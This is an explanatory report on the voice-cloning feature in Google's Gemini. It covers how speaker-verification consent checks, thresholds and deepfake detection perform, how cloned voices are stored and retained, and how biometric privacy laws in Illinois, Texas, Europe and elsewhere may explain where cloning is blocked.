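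$$s(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert \, \lVert e_2 \rVert}.$$

To get the top line, the software multiplies each number in $e_1$ by the number in the same position in $e_2$ and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, treated as arrows in space, so only their directions affect the score. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more similar voices. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

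Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) used this formula in *OpenSVBench* to test 18 publicly available systems. Their method can split long recordings into pieces and average the embeddings. A consent check could do the same with a 30-second sample.

Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold its developers chose, and treats the recordings as a match if the score reaches it. No threshold gets every case right, because a person's voice sounds different depending on their mood, their health and the microphone, and some people sound very alike.

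### Choosing the threshold

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by the wrong speaker that a system lets through. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of attempts by the right speaker that it refuses. Both depend on the threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{FAR}(\theta) = P(s \ge \theta \mid \text{different speakers}), \qquad \mathrm{FRR}(\theta) = P(s < \theta \mid \text{same speaker}).$$

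Raising the threshold score for a match keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine speakers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that two recordings of one person score 0.7 on average, that recordings of two different people score 0.2, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
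|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.45 | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 0.50 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 0.55 | 0.02% | 6.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.003% | 15.9% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, which here is 0.62%. Researchers often report it because it describes a system in one number that doesn't depend on a user's choice of threshold. But a working service must use a fixed threshold, and *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EER does not directly measure the risk at that setting.

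One way to pick is to give each kind of mistake a cost. If a share $\pi$ of requests come from the right speaker, the average cost of a request is

$$D(\theta) = C_R \, \pi \, \mathrm{FRR}(\theta) + C_A \, (1 - \pi) \, \mathrm{FAR}(\theta),$$

where $C_R$ is the cost of refusing the right person and $C_A$ the cost of accepting the wrong one. Shangguan and colleagues set $\pi$ at 0.05 and made the two costs equal, as if nearly everyone were an impostor. Google's consent check probably receives mostly honest requests, but a wrongful clone can do much more harm than a refusal.

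### An illustrative calculation

Suppose Google receives 10,000 requests, 200 of them from impostors who read the consent statement in their own voices. With a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 3%, the system would create 2 wrongful clones and reject 294 of the 9,800 honest requests. These figures are illustrative, since Google's real ones are unknown.

The system would also refuse 198 impostors, so about 60% of the people it refused would be honest. Google could not treat a refusal as good evidence of fraud, even with software this accurate.

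A stricter threshold might lower false acceptance to 0.1% and raise false rejection to 10%. The expected number of wrongful clones would fall from 2 to 0.2, but the system would reject 980 honest people, or about 380 extra rejections for each wrongful clone prevented. That could still be worthwhile, because most honest people can record the statement again, while the victim of a clone may lose their savings. It's much harder to justify if the software keeps rejecting the same people however often they try.

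### Short, noisy and cross-language recordings

The lowest published error rates come from fairly easy tests. Shangguan and colleagues cite a system with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.14% on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard test that uses English speech from the media. Their own benchmark includes more than nine million comparisons across 11 kinds of difficulty, such as distant microphones, background noise and changes of language. The best of the 18 systems they tested had an average EER of 9.96%. It uses the same underlying speech model as the system that scored 0.14%, so the harder recordings probably explain most of the gap.

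Shangguan and colleagues ran each system as its developers released it, without adjusting the scores for different conditions. A company that tuned its system to the recordings it expected should do better.

Very short clips and overlapping voices caused some of the largest average increases in errors across all 18 systems, some of which were weak.

| Recordings | Easiest condition | EER | Hardest condition | EER |
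|---|---|---|---|---|
| English media speech | 3 seconds | 4.7% | 0.5 seconds | 31.2% |
| Chinese media speech | 3 seconds | 15.6% | 0.5 seconds | 36.1% |
| Meetings (AliMeeting) | Light overlap | 4.8% | Heavy overlap | 17.6% |
| Conversations at home (CHiME-6) | Light overlap | 14.8% | Heavy overlap | 30.0% |

Systems designed for short clips do better. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 8.3% on one-second clips, less than half the rate of the system it built on. Length should matter less for Gemini, which asks for about 30 seconds of reference audio. Google's earlier service, Chirp 3, asked for a consent recording of about ten seconds, and a similar length for Gemini would give the software ample speech to compare.

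Recording conditions are more likely to cause errors. In *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations*, Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested four embedding models on distant speech, noise and music, and all four performed worse when conditions differed from those in training. In Shangguan and colleagues' benchmark, changes of device and changes of distance from the microphone each produced average equal error rates between 15% and 18%.

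A change in the way someone speaks can matter even more. The strongest systems in that benchmark had EERs of 26% to 27% when the recordings came from different genres of media. Kamel and colleagues found an average EER of 8.3% when both recordings were emotionally neutral, 19.1% when both were fearful, and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. Software might therefore fail to match an actor's two recordings if the actor performs the reference audio with great feeling and then reads the consent statement in a flat voice.

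Kamel and colleagues' figures warrant some caution because they are averages across 12 models, five of which are general speech models without a component trained to tell speakers apart. The researchers also could not confirm that every result came from the model named beside it, or that every test had altered the audio as intended.

Language also makes matching harder because an embedding captures some of the language as well as the voice. The task is hardest when the software must recognise one person speaking two languages and reject different people speaking the same language. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026), an entry to a competition on cross-language verification, reports that one system's EER rose from 0.75% in the easiest combination of languages to 5.18% in the hardest.

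Researchers can separate the effect of language from differences between individuals by testing the same bilingual speakers in different languages. *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) did this with five languages of the Iberian peninsula. The change of language was the main cause of the loss of accuracy, though differences between speakers explained part of it.

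Better training can remove much of this effect. *Dual-LoRA* (2026) describes a system trained to separate the speaker's identity from the language. The system reduced the EER in the hardest case from 5.19% to 1.62%, and the overall EER from 3.07% to 0.91%. Google may need something similar, since Gemini's two speech models each support more than 100 languages. Someone whose language has no approved consent statement might have to submit reference audio in one language and consent in another.

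An honest customer can avoid most of these problems by making both recordings in one sitting, with the same microphone and in the same language. This is harder for someone who wants to use old reference audio, such as a patient with home videos from before an illness. Such mismatches tend to make two recordings of one person seem less alike, so with a fixed threshold they would probably cause the software to refuse more honest people rather than allow more wrongful clones.

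### Uneven accuracy across groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Even two groups with the same EER may reach it at different thresholds. If women's matching recordings typically scored 0.6 and men's 0.7, a single threshold would wrongly reject more women. Kamel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each group's false acceptance and false rejection rates at one shared threshold, but most published figures are EERs.

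The paper's own comparison by sex found a small gap in clean recordings, averaging 0.86 percentage points across the 12 models. With added noise, the gap ranged from 1.2 to 4.9 points and was largest with other people talking in the background. In clean speech, nine models performed better for one sex and three for the other. Some of the increase with noise may be due to chance, because each group had 5,000 clean comparisons but only 555 in each noisy condition.

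Developers can reduce such gaps during training. *Fair-Gate* (2026) describes a method that penalises a system for learning shortcuts that work better for one sex, and limits how much information about sex the embedding contains. The method narrowed the difference in error rates between the sexes at shared thresholds, most clearly in the hardest tests.

Accents and dialects cause much higher error rates. The strongest systems in Shangguan and colleagues' benchmark had EERs of 20% to 22% on this part of the test, which combines two collections of recordings. These figures aren't broken down by accent. The systems' rankings on the two collections agreed only moderately, so a system that does well on one set of accents may not do well on another.

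There is less evidence on age. *SVeritas* (2025), another benchmark of difficult conditions, found that robustness varied with age group, gender and linguistic background. An adult benchmark would be a poor guide to how a consent check performs on young children, whose voices are still changing.

The worst figure is for people with dysarthria, a group of speech disorders that make it hard to control the muscles used for speaking. Kamel and colleagues found an average EER of 31.8% on their recordings, where guessing would give 50%. That average includes five general speech models, which raise it above what a proper verification system would get. Across all of the experiments, those five had average EERs of 33% to 42%, compared with 10% to 18% for the models trained to recognise speakers. The recordings also came from a different collection from those of healthy speakers, so the disorder may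 not account for the whole difference between the two groups.

Even a much smaller gap would matter, because motor neurone disease often causes dysarthria and people with the disease have some of the best reasons to clone their voices. Recording again would help if background noise spoiled the first attempt, but it would do little for someone whose speech the software handles badly every time.

### Why a match does not prove that a person spoke

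A clone or an old recording of the target may match the reference audio, and so may a genuine recording played through a loudspeaker.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested three voice-cloning systems against a leading verification model. The model's false acceptance rate was 0.01% in ordinary use, but it accepted a high share of the clones from all three systems. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker was above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of one person. The cloning required 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech, which is easy to find for a public figure but harder for most private individuals.

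A higher threshold is a poor defence against clones this similar. If clones in the invented example above scored 0.55 on average, with the same spread as the other scores, a threshold of 0.50 would let 69% of them through. Raising it to 0.60 would still let 31% through and would refuse 16% of honest people.

Suppose all 200 impostors in the earlier calculation submit synthetic consent recordings and the system accepts 30% of them. It would create 60 wrongful clones instead of 2, and it would still refuse 294 honest people. If only half of the impostors used synthetic speech, it would create 31 wrongful clones. The system's ordinary false acceptance rate would be 1% in both cases, so Google could publish that figure accurately and still mislead readers about the risk.

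A liveness test checks that a real person is present and speaking during the test. A common method, used by some other companies, is to ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen phrase that an earlier recording will not contain. A provider can also look for the distortions a loudspeaker adds, or ask for a video in which the speaker's lips move with the words. Google's guide describes no liveness test, and its API accepts both recordings even if the developer has had them for months.

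A random phrase is a much better test of whether a recording is new than of whether a person spoke it, because text-to-speech software can read any phrase. Liveness tests also make cloning less convenient. For example, an actor would have to take part in a session with the provider instead of emailing two files to a publisher.

### Detecting synthetic speech

A synthetic-speech detector learns from many real and generated recordings to find differences that people may not be able to hear. It gives each new recording a score, which the provider compares with a threshold. The detector therefore misses some synthetic speech and wrongly flags some real speech.

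Companies can run a spoofing detector and a speaker verification system one after the other, or combine their scores. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) tested a newer approach in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, using AI models that process audio and can explain their decisions in words. These models performed competitively, although the older method of running separate systems in sequence still did better in some respects. A written explanation could help a customer understand why the software refused a genuine recording.

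The best-known public tests of detectors are the ASVspoof challenges. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest edition, which used recordings from far more speakers than earlier editions and added adversarial attacks designed to mislead a detector. The attacks significantly compromised the organisers' baseline systems, but the competitors' systems did substantially better.

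ASVspoof 5 also tests whether detectors can handle a wider range of attacks than they trained on. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the ASVspoof 5 training data contain eight text-to-speech methods. The final test has 16 kinds of attack, including software that changes one person's recorded voice into another's. The organisers also compressed the audio in various ways to imitate phone calls and stored files.

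Older tests have become too easy to be informative. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested six detectors on a sample from ASVspoof 2019, and all scored above 0.978, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On In-the-Wild, a more natural collection of recordings, the best detector had an equal error rate of 1.2%.

The same detector may not catch the newest clones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that In-the-Wild and the other main collections contain no speech from several generators released in 2024 and 2025. It also cites research from 2022 in which detectors with 99% accuracy on ASVspoof had EERs above 50% on recordings from elsewhere, which is worse than guessing. When researchers tested leading detectors on deepfakes collected from the internet in 2024, scores on a similar scale fell by about half, enough to bring a nearly perfect detector close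 to guessing.

Newer competitions try to measure this problem directly. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the ImageCLEF 2026 competition, in which some teams generated speech in the voices of 16 people and others tried to detect it. The detection teams did not know in advance which generators they would face, so a detector that had learned only the patterns of a few generators would fail on the rest.

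Commercial detectors may be improving quickly. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one such product, cites an October 2026 post by the testing company Podonos. According to the post's title, 13 systems had passed 95%. That figure doesn't show how often the detectors flagged real speech. This matters for a consent check because, with a large number of honest customers, even a low rate of false flags would affect many people.

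The earlier calculation shows what a detector might add. Suppose, again using invented rates, that the detector catches 90% of synthetic recordings from familiar generators but only 50% from unfamiliar ones, and wrongly flags 1% of real recordings. Suppose also that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the speaker verification system.

| Consent check, for 10,000 requests | Wrongful clones | Honest people refused |
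|---|---|---|
| Matching only; all 200 impostors use their own voices | 2 | 294 |
| Matching only; all 200 use synthetic speech | 60 | 294 |
| Matching and a detector; familiar generator | 6 | 389 |
| Matching and a detector; unfamiliar generator | 30 | 389 |

Google can detect speech from its own models more easily, because it can train a detector on as much of that speech as it likes and look for its own watermark. But impostors who already have a clone of the target are more likely to have made it with another company's software, and Google cannot know in advance which.

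## How cloned voices are stored: voice IDs and client keys

Once two recordings have passed the consent check, the developer chooses between a voice ID, which points to a clone that Google stores, and a client key, which the developer keeps. The choice affects how long the clone lasts and who could steal it.

### The two storage modes

The `store` setting in the request that creates the voice determines whether the developer gets a voice ID or a client key. The default, `store=True`, stores the voice and returns an ID beginning `voice_`, while `store=False` returns a client key beginning `voicekey_`. Google's *Voice replication* page describes the keys as "stateless", a programming term for a service that does not need to keep any information between requests.

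| | Voice ID | Client key |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | `store=True` (default) | `store=False` |
| Who keeps the voice | Google | The developer |
| Limit | 200 per project | No number given ("client-managed") |
| Lifetime | One year from last use | Seven days |
| Kinds of voice | Cloned or designed | Cloned only |

A project is the unit Google uses to manage a developer's access and billing. Voices designed from a written description count towards the same limit of 200, so a games studio that has designed 150 character voices can store only 50 clones.

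Google automatically deletes a cloned voice after a year without use. In late September 2026, Google's speech guide gave the voice's lifetime only as "1 year". By late October, Google had added that the year restarts whenever the developer generates speech with the voice or uses it as the base for a remixed one. The addition may be a new rule or a clearer account of the old one. Google's release notes up to 13 October mention no change.

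Under the October wording, generating one sentence a year keeps a voice from expiring, so a narrator who consented in 2026 could still have a working clone in 2036 without anyone having asked them again. With a fixed one-year limit, a company would have to create the voice again every year and submit a consent recording each time.

### What happens when a developer asks for speech

To generate a sentence in a narrator's voice, a publisher's software sends a POST request to `/v1beta/interactions` with the publisher's API key, the name of the speech model, the text and any delivery instructions. The `voice` field contains the voice ID or the client key, depending on the mode, so the publisher doesn't send either recording again.

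A voice ID is only a label, so Google must already hold whatever data represents the narrator's voice. Google's software looks up the ID, loads the data and generates the sentence. If Google has deleted the voice, the ID no longer works and the publisher has to create the voice again from both recordings.

With a client key, Google should not need to store any record of the narrator. Google has not described what a `voicekey_` string contains, but Google Cloud's Chirp 3 keys represent the voice data as text. If Gemini's keys work the same way, the software extracts the voice data from the key, generates the speech and then discards the data. The key stops working after seven days.

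A voice embedding is small enough to store as a text string. Google's 2018 system used embeddings of 256 numbers, and one that size comes to about 1,400 characters of text if each number takes up four bytes. Thirty seconds of uncompressed audio would need about 1.9 million characters.

Google would also have to stop people from forging keys. Otherwise an attacker could compute an embedding from any recording, pack it into the right format and skip the consent check. The usual solution is to encrypt or digitally sign the key, including its expiry date, so that the developer can't change the date. Google hasn't published its method, but it almost certainly needs similar protection.

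Fish Audio, another voice-cloning company, offers a mode that stores even less. The developer sends the original sample with every request, and the company keeps nothing on its servers afterwards. A provider using such a system would have to check consent with every request or trust the developer. Google's key avoids this because it can also serve as proof that the voice passed the consent check earlier in the week.

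A request for two-person dialogue accepts only preset voices, so a publisher with two cloned narrators has to join separate recordings, whichever storage mode it uses. By default, each recording is a WAV file that begins with 44 bytes describing the audio, and Google advises developers to remove these bytes or request raw audio instead. The publisher also can't use the guide's method for making two speakers talk over each other, which requires both voices in one request.

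Google gives no reason for the rule. The rule makes it slightly more work to fake a conversation between two real people, but it would hardly affect scam calls, which usually need only one cloned voice.

### Listing and deleting voices

A developer can list a project's stored voices with a GET request to `/v1beta/voices`. The list shows custom voices first, from newest to oldest, then Google's preset voices. Setting the `type` filter to `replicated` limits the list to clones. One page of results can hold 1,000 voices, so a single request can return every clone in the project.

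A company can use the list to check whose voices it has stored, if it named them sensibly. The list covers stored voices, so client keys presumably don't appear in it. A company that uses keys needs its own record of which key belongs to which person, and nothing on Google's side would reveal a mistake in that record.

Google's speech guide explains automatic deletion but describes no request for deleting a voice sooner. Google may offer one in AI Studio or elsewhere in the API. If it doesn't, a narrator who withdraws consent has to wait until a year after the voice was last used, and a single accidental request would restart the wait. The developer also couldn't delete an unneeded voice to make room under the 200-voice limit.

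Other companies document deletion in more detail. OpenAI's *Delete voice consent* describes a request that deletes a stored consent recording, which has its own ID. Google's guide doesn't describe a separate consent record that a developer could look up or delete.

### A service with 1,000 narrators

An audiobook company that wanted to offer clones of 1,000 narrators would need five projects, because each project can store only 200. The guide does not say whether Google allows customers to spread voices over several projects to get around the limit.

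Client keys avoid the limit but expire every week. Keeping 1,000 keys valid all year would take

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{365}{7} \approx 52{,}000$$

creations, or about 143 a day. Google's guide gives no rate limit for creating voices in Gemini. At Chirp 3's limit of ten keys a minute for each project, renewing all 1,000 would take 100 minutes a week, which is no great obstacle for an automated system.

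Renewing a key apparently requires submitting the consent recording again, because Google describes no way to extend a key and both storage modes start with the same request, which includes reference audio and consent audio. The sample code for Chirp 3 works this way too. But the Gemini guide does not ask for a new consent recording each time, so the company could probably submit the same two files every week without involving the narrator.

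The seven-day limit on each key is therefore a weak protection for the speaker, because the company can keep making new keys for as long as it has the files. Google could use the weekly renewal to check that the narrator still agrees, for example by requiring a consent recording that includes a recent date. That would be a real safeguard, but most businesses would find it impractical to have 1,000 people record a sentence every week.

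Google could also refuse a narrator at renewal. The same two files should get the same score each time, so a narrator who passed once would normally keep passing. Refusals are more likely after Google updates the comparison software or raises the threshold, when some narrators who passed before could suddenly fail. If the software instead wrongly rejected 3% of honest requests at random, the company would face about 1,560 refusals a year.

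The company could store the voices of its 200 busiest narrators and use keys for the other 800, which would reduce the number of keys it creates to about 42,000 a year. A better plan is to create a key only when a narrator has work. If each narrator's voice were needed in ten weeks of the year, the company would create 10,000 keys, and fewer than 200 would be valid on an average day, so a thief who broke into its server would find far fewer usable keys.

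### A central store against scattered keys

Google's store of voices is an attractive target because it holds clones from many customers. Google probably protects its servers much better than a small publisher does, but a successful attack could expose far more people. The damage would depend on what the attacker stole, since any cloning tool could use the original recordings, but embeddings might work only with Google's own models.

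Some providers, such as the French AI company Mistral, let developers retrieve the original recording behind a stored voice through the API. This helps a developer who has lost the file, but a thief with access to the account could download it too. Google's guide describes a sample recording that developers can retrieve for designed voices, but mentions no equivalent for clones.

Google could also search a central store of voices. It could compute an embedding from a recording of an unknown speaker and compare it with every stored voice, and investigators with a court order might ask it to. Nothing in the guide suggests that Google does this. A search could also protect people by finding every stored clone of someone who complains that a stranger has copied their voice. Google could not search client keys this way if it keeps no copies of them.

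Client keys shift the risk of theft to the developer. A thief might find them in a database, a backup, a log file or the code of a web page. Willison's test page calls the Gemini API directly from the visitor's browser, which works because Google allows requests from any website. The page asks visitors for their own API key and keeps it only in memory. A less careful developer might put the company's API key and a narrator's client key in the page's code, where any visitor could copy them.

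A stolen API key is a bigger danger for stored voices than for client keys. Anyone who has the project's API key can list its stored voices and use their IDs to generate speech with up to 200 clones. With client keys, the thief also needs the narrator's `voicekey_` string.

Google's speech guide doesn't make clear whether a client key is tied to the project that created it. If it is, a thief would need access to that project as well as the key; otherwise, the thief could use the narrator's voice from any Gemini account with the key alone.

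Gemini's voice IDs probably belong to the project that created them, because Google counts and lists stored voices by project. Soniox, a speech company, states that its own cloned voices are tied to projects in this way. Google's documentation is less clear about keys from its earlier service, Chirp 3. Google Cloud tells customers to copy the key into the settings of a separate product for building conversational agents, so the key works in more than one product, but this doesn't show that it works in another customer's project.

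The guide also gives no way to revoke a client key before it expires. Revocation is harder without a central record, but Google could check each request against a list of cancelled keys. The list would stay short because Google could drop each entry after seven days. For now, a developer who discovers a leak can replace the project's API key, but this helps only if the client key doesn't work outside the project.

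Expiry limits the damage from key theft. A key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, although a scammer needs only a few minutes to generate a ransom message. Losing the recordings is more serious, and a company that renews its keys every week has to keep the recordings accessible. A thief who takes both of a narrator's recordings could reuse them to get a new key, or a stored voice that lasts for years.

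The safest arrangement is therefore to keep the 1,000 narrators' recordings on a separate, well-protected system that only renews keys. The servers that generate audiobooks would receive only the keys they need that week.

### What Google keeps

Setting `store=False` tells Google not to keep the voice for later use, but it doesn't stop Google from keeping other data, such as the text customers submit and the speech they get back.

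Google keeps prompts, any accompanying context and the model's output for 55 days to detect violations of its prohibited use policy, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page. Authorised employees may examine material that automated systems have flagged. Google says it does not use these records for training. A TTS model's output is audio, so speech in a narrator's cloned voice could remain on Google's servers for weeks after the client key has expired.

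Google also keeps logs for developers' own use. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these cover everything from the request to the response and are separate from the abuse-monitoring records. Logging is on by default for the type of request that generates speech, at least in projects with billing enabled, and the project's owner can turn it off. Google deletes the logs after 55 days by default. If they include the `voice` field, someone with access to them could find client keys that still work.

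A third setting is easy to confuse with the first because they share a name. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a `store` setting for requests sent through the Interactions API on a separate platform for businesses. This setting is on by default and makes Google keep prompts, responses and the conversation state. The Gemini API also generates speech through an Interactions API, so a developer shouldn't assume that setting `store=False` when creating a voice also applies to later requests.

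| Data | How long Google keeps it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stored voice | One year from last use | Generating speech |
| Prompts, context and output | 55 days | Detecting abuse |
| Developer's logs | 55 days by default; the owner can turn logging off | The developer's own use |
| Reference audio and consent recording | Not stated in the speech guide | Not stated |

The last row matters most to the person whose voice is cloned. Neither recording is on the list of material kept for abuse monitoring. The listed item "context" might cover them, but the developer sends the recordings in the request that creates the voice, before there is any prompt.

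Google would have reasons to keep both the consent recording and the reference audio. The consent recording is evidence if a speaker later denies having agreed, and the reference audio would let Google rebuild the clone when it replaces its speech models. Soniox tells customers to recompute their cloned voices for each new model. Google already keeps data for a similar purpose in model tuning, where customers adjust a model with their own examples. Under an April 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google could keep those examples to tune a newer model later, but promised to delete them when the customer deleted the tuned model.

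Those terms are older than Gemini's voice cloning and don't mention it. Cloning a voice probably doesn't count as tuning either, if it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A speaker can't rely on the promise about deletion, and keeping the recordings also exposes Google to legal risk in places that regulate voiceprints.

Whether Google may train its models on customers' data depends largely on whether the customers pay. Google says it may use material covered by its terms for "Unpaid Services" to improve its products and train its models. According to a machine-written summary published in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, this applies to prompts and responses on the free tier but not on the paid tier. Under the April 2025 terms, customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom got the paid tier's data protections even when they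 used the service for free.

It is still unclear what happens to voice samples. A recording uploaded to an unpaid service could well count as submitted content, so people outside those countries should probably assume that Google may train on it unless the current terms rule this out. The speaker may not know which tier applies, because the developer chooses it and the consent recording doesn't include it.

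Paying customers can also give up this protection for some of their data by sharing selected logs with Google as a dataset, which then falls under the unpaid terms. Google tells developers to leave personal and sensitive information out of these datasets. Speech in a real person's cloned voice arguably counts as such information, even if the words are harmless.

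## Where cloning is blocked, and the laws on voiceprints and voice rights

Google AI Studio does not offer voice cloning in Illinois, Texas, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland or India, according to *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026) by the French news site Actu Alt Plus. The site reported that Google had given no reason. The most likely reason is the law on biometric data, but this is an inference, and it fits some of the six places much better than others.

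### What Google blocks

Loupia (2026) also reported in *Gemini 3.8* that Google had excluded Europe from voice cloning. The rest of the service is still available there, so a developer in Paris can design a voice from a written description or use Google's 30 preset voices and its larger library. Google lists Norway, Poland, Spain and Switzerland among the regions where AI Studio and the Gemini API are available.

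It is unclear whether the block extends to the API. Google's developer guide lists no regional limit on cloning in AI Studio or through the API, but it may omit a restriction that Google's servers enforce. A block on AI Studio alone would do little to reduce Google's legal risk, because the same laws would apply to a clone made through the API.

The block also seems to depend on where the developer is. If so, a developer in Ohio could upload recordings of a narrator in Chicago, and Google would create the voice even though Illinois is blocked. For the same reason, the block does little to protect people in blocked places from fraud. A criminal elsewhere can clone the voice of someone in London and phone that person's parents.

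### Why biometric law is the likeliest reason

Google blocks only the feature that copies a real person's voice. Actu Alt Plus pointed out that EU transparency rules for AI began to apply on 2 August 2026, less than two months before the release, but found no stated link between the two. The rules are a less likely reason for the block because their duty to mark AI-generated audio also covers designed and preset voices, which Google still offers in Europe.

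Google has also excluded Illinois and Texas from a feature before. PetaPixel's *Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal in Two States* (2025) reported that people there could not use a Google Photos feature for editing pictures by spoken request. Google said only that the feature was not available in all regions. No court had ruled the tool illegal, despite the article's title.

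Google has agreed to large settlements in both states. In Illinois, it agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million over face recognition in Google Photos, and in 2025 to pay $8.75 million over voice and face models of school pupils in the state. In Texas, it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle several privacy claims, including one that it had collected voiceprints and face scans without consent. Another AI company, xAI, excludes Illinois from its voice cloning service.

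Biometric law can't fully explain which places are blocked, though. Colorado has required consent for collecting voiceprints since July 2025, and Brazil classes biometric data as sensitive, but neither is on the list. Google may have blocked the places where it thinks a lawsuit or fine is most likely or would be most expensive.

| Place | Main law | Consent to collect a voiceprint | Highest standard penalty | Who can enforce it |
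|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Biometric Information Privacy Act | Written release | $5,000 per person, or actual losses if higher | Anyone affected |
| Texas | Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act | Informed consent in any form | $25,000 per violation | The state's attorney general |
| European Economic Area | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Usually explicit consent | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Regulators; individuals can claim compensation |
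| United Kingdom | UK GDPR | Usually explicit consent | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The regulator; individuals can claim compensation |
| Switzerland | Federal Act on Data Protection | Explicit, where the law requires consent | 250,000 francs, usually for the person responsible | Cantonal prosecutors |
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Clear affirmative consent | 2.5 billion rupees | The Data Protection Board |

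### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 requires a company to get a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint. The company must first tell the person in writing that it is collecting the voiceprint, why, and how long it will keep the data.

Illinois amended the law in 2024 to allow electronic signatures, which include an "electronic sound" that a person attaches to a record intending to sign it. A narrator who read a proper written notice and then recorded a sentence agreeing to it might therefore have signed a valid release, even though the consent was spoken.

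Google Cloud's consent statement for Chirp 3 gives a purpose but does not say how long Google will keep the data, so it would not be enough without a notice that gives the retention period. Google could show the speaker that notice, but in many cases it never deals with the speaker directly. When a publisher's developer uploads the files, Google would have to rely on the publisher to deliver the notice and keep proof of it.

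Google's storage rules could also conflict with BIPA, which requires a company to destroy a voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Google deletes a stored voice a year after the developer last uses it. If a narrator made both recordings in 2026 and had no further contact with Google, but the publisher used the clone every week, the voice would still be on Google's servers in 2030, after the legal deadline.

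Even consent in the correct form may not be enough. BIPA also forbids companies to sell, lease, trade or "otherwise profit from" a person's biometric identifier, even if the person agrees. Google charges for speech generated from a cloned voice, which looks like profit in the ordinary sense. Some federal judges have applied the rule only when a company passes on the biometric data itself or builds it into what it sells. This narrower reading may still cover a cloning service, because its product reproduces the person's voice.

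All of this depends on whether Google holds a voiceprint. BIPA names voiceprints but does not define them. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a 2024 case about Facebook's face recognition, a federal appeals court ruled that the law covers only data that can identify someone. The court found that the numbers Facebook computed from the faces of people without accounts could not identify anyone, so the law did not cover them.

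Google probably compares speakers using an embedding, which would be hard to defend on that basis because its purpose is to show whether two recordings come from the same person. Google could argue that a match does not reveal the person's name, but that argument is weaker if the company also holds an account, file name or contract that shows the name.

The data used to generate speech is a closer case because it could probably also help to recognise the speaker. Under *Zellmer*, what the data can do matters more than how Google intends to use it, so the answer might depend on technical evidence. For example, an expert could test how often software correctly matches the stored data for each of 1,000 clones to a new recording of the same speaker.

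The consent check can itself violate BIPA. When an attacker submits a clip of somebody else, Google has to analyse the victim's voice to discover that the speakers do not match. The victim has not signed a release and may never learn that this happened. Judges might be sympathetic because the check protects the victim, but BIPA has no general exception for preventing fraud.

The potential damages are large because people can sue without proving harm, as the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed in 2019. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If Google cloned the voices of 10,000 people in Illinois without valid releases, it could owe between $10 million and $50 million. After the court ruled in 2023 that every scan counted as a new violation, legislators amended the law in 2024 to limit each person to one payment for repeated collection by the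 same method.

### Texas

Texas also lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers, but it requires only that a company inform people and get their consent before collecting one for a commercial purpose, and neither step has to be in writing. A spoken consent recording could satisfy this if someone had explained beforehand what Google would collect.

An amendment that took effect in January 2026 makes the law more favourable to voice cloning. It exempts the processing of biometric identifiers in developing or offering AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. Generating speech for an audiobook does not identify anyone, so the data behind a cloned voice appears to be exempt even if it is a voiceprint. Comparing two speakers is closer to identification, but the amendment separately exempts AI systems that prevent fraud and identity theft.

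On this reading, Google could probably offer cloning in Texas. But courts have had little time to interpret the new exemptions, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. Google has just paid that office more than a billion dollars, so it has good reason to wait for another company to test the exemptions.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The GDPR applies to all personal data, so it covers a narrator's recordings and cloned voice even if neither counts as a voiceprint. It has stricter rules for biometric data that a company uses "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. Most companies can process that data only with the person's explicit consent.

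This definition depends on purpose, so it may separate two kinds of data that BIPA could treat alike. An embedding used only to generate speech might fall under the ordinary rules. Comparing speakers is more likely to fall under the strict rules, because European regulators have applied those to checking that a person is who they claim to be, as well as to searching for an unknown person. Switzerland's law covers biometric data that uniquely identifies someone and doesn't mention purpose, so it is easier to argue there that an embedding used only to generate speech is sensitive too.

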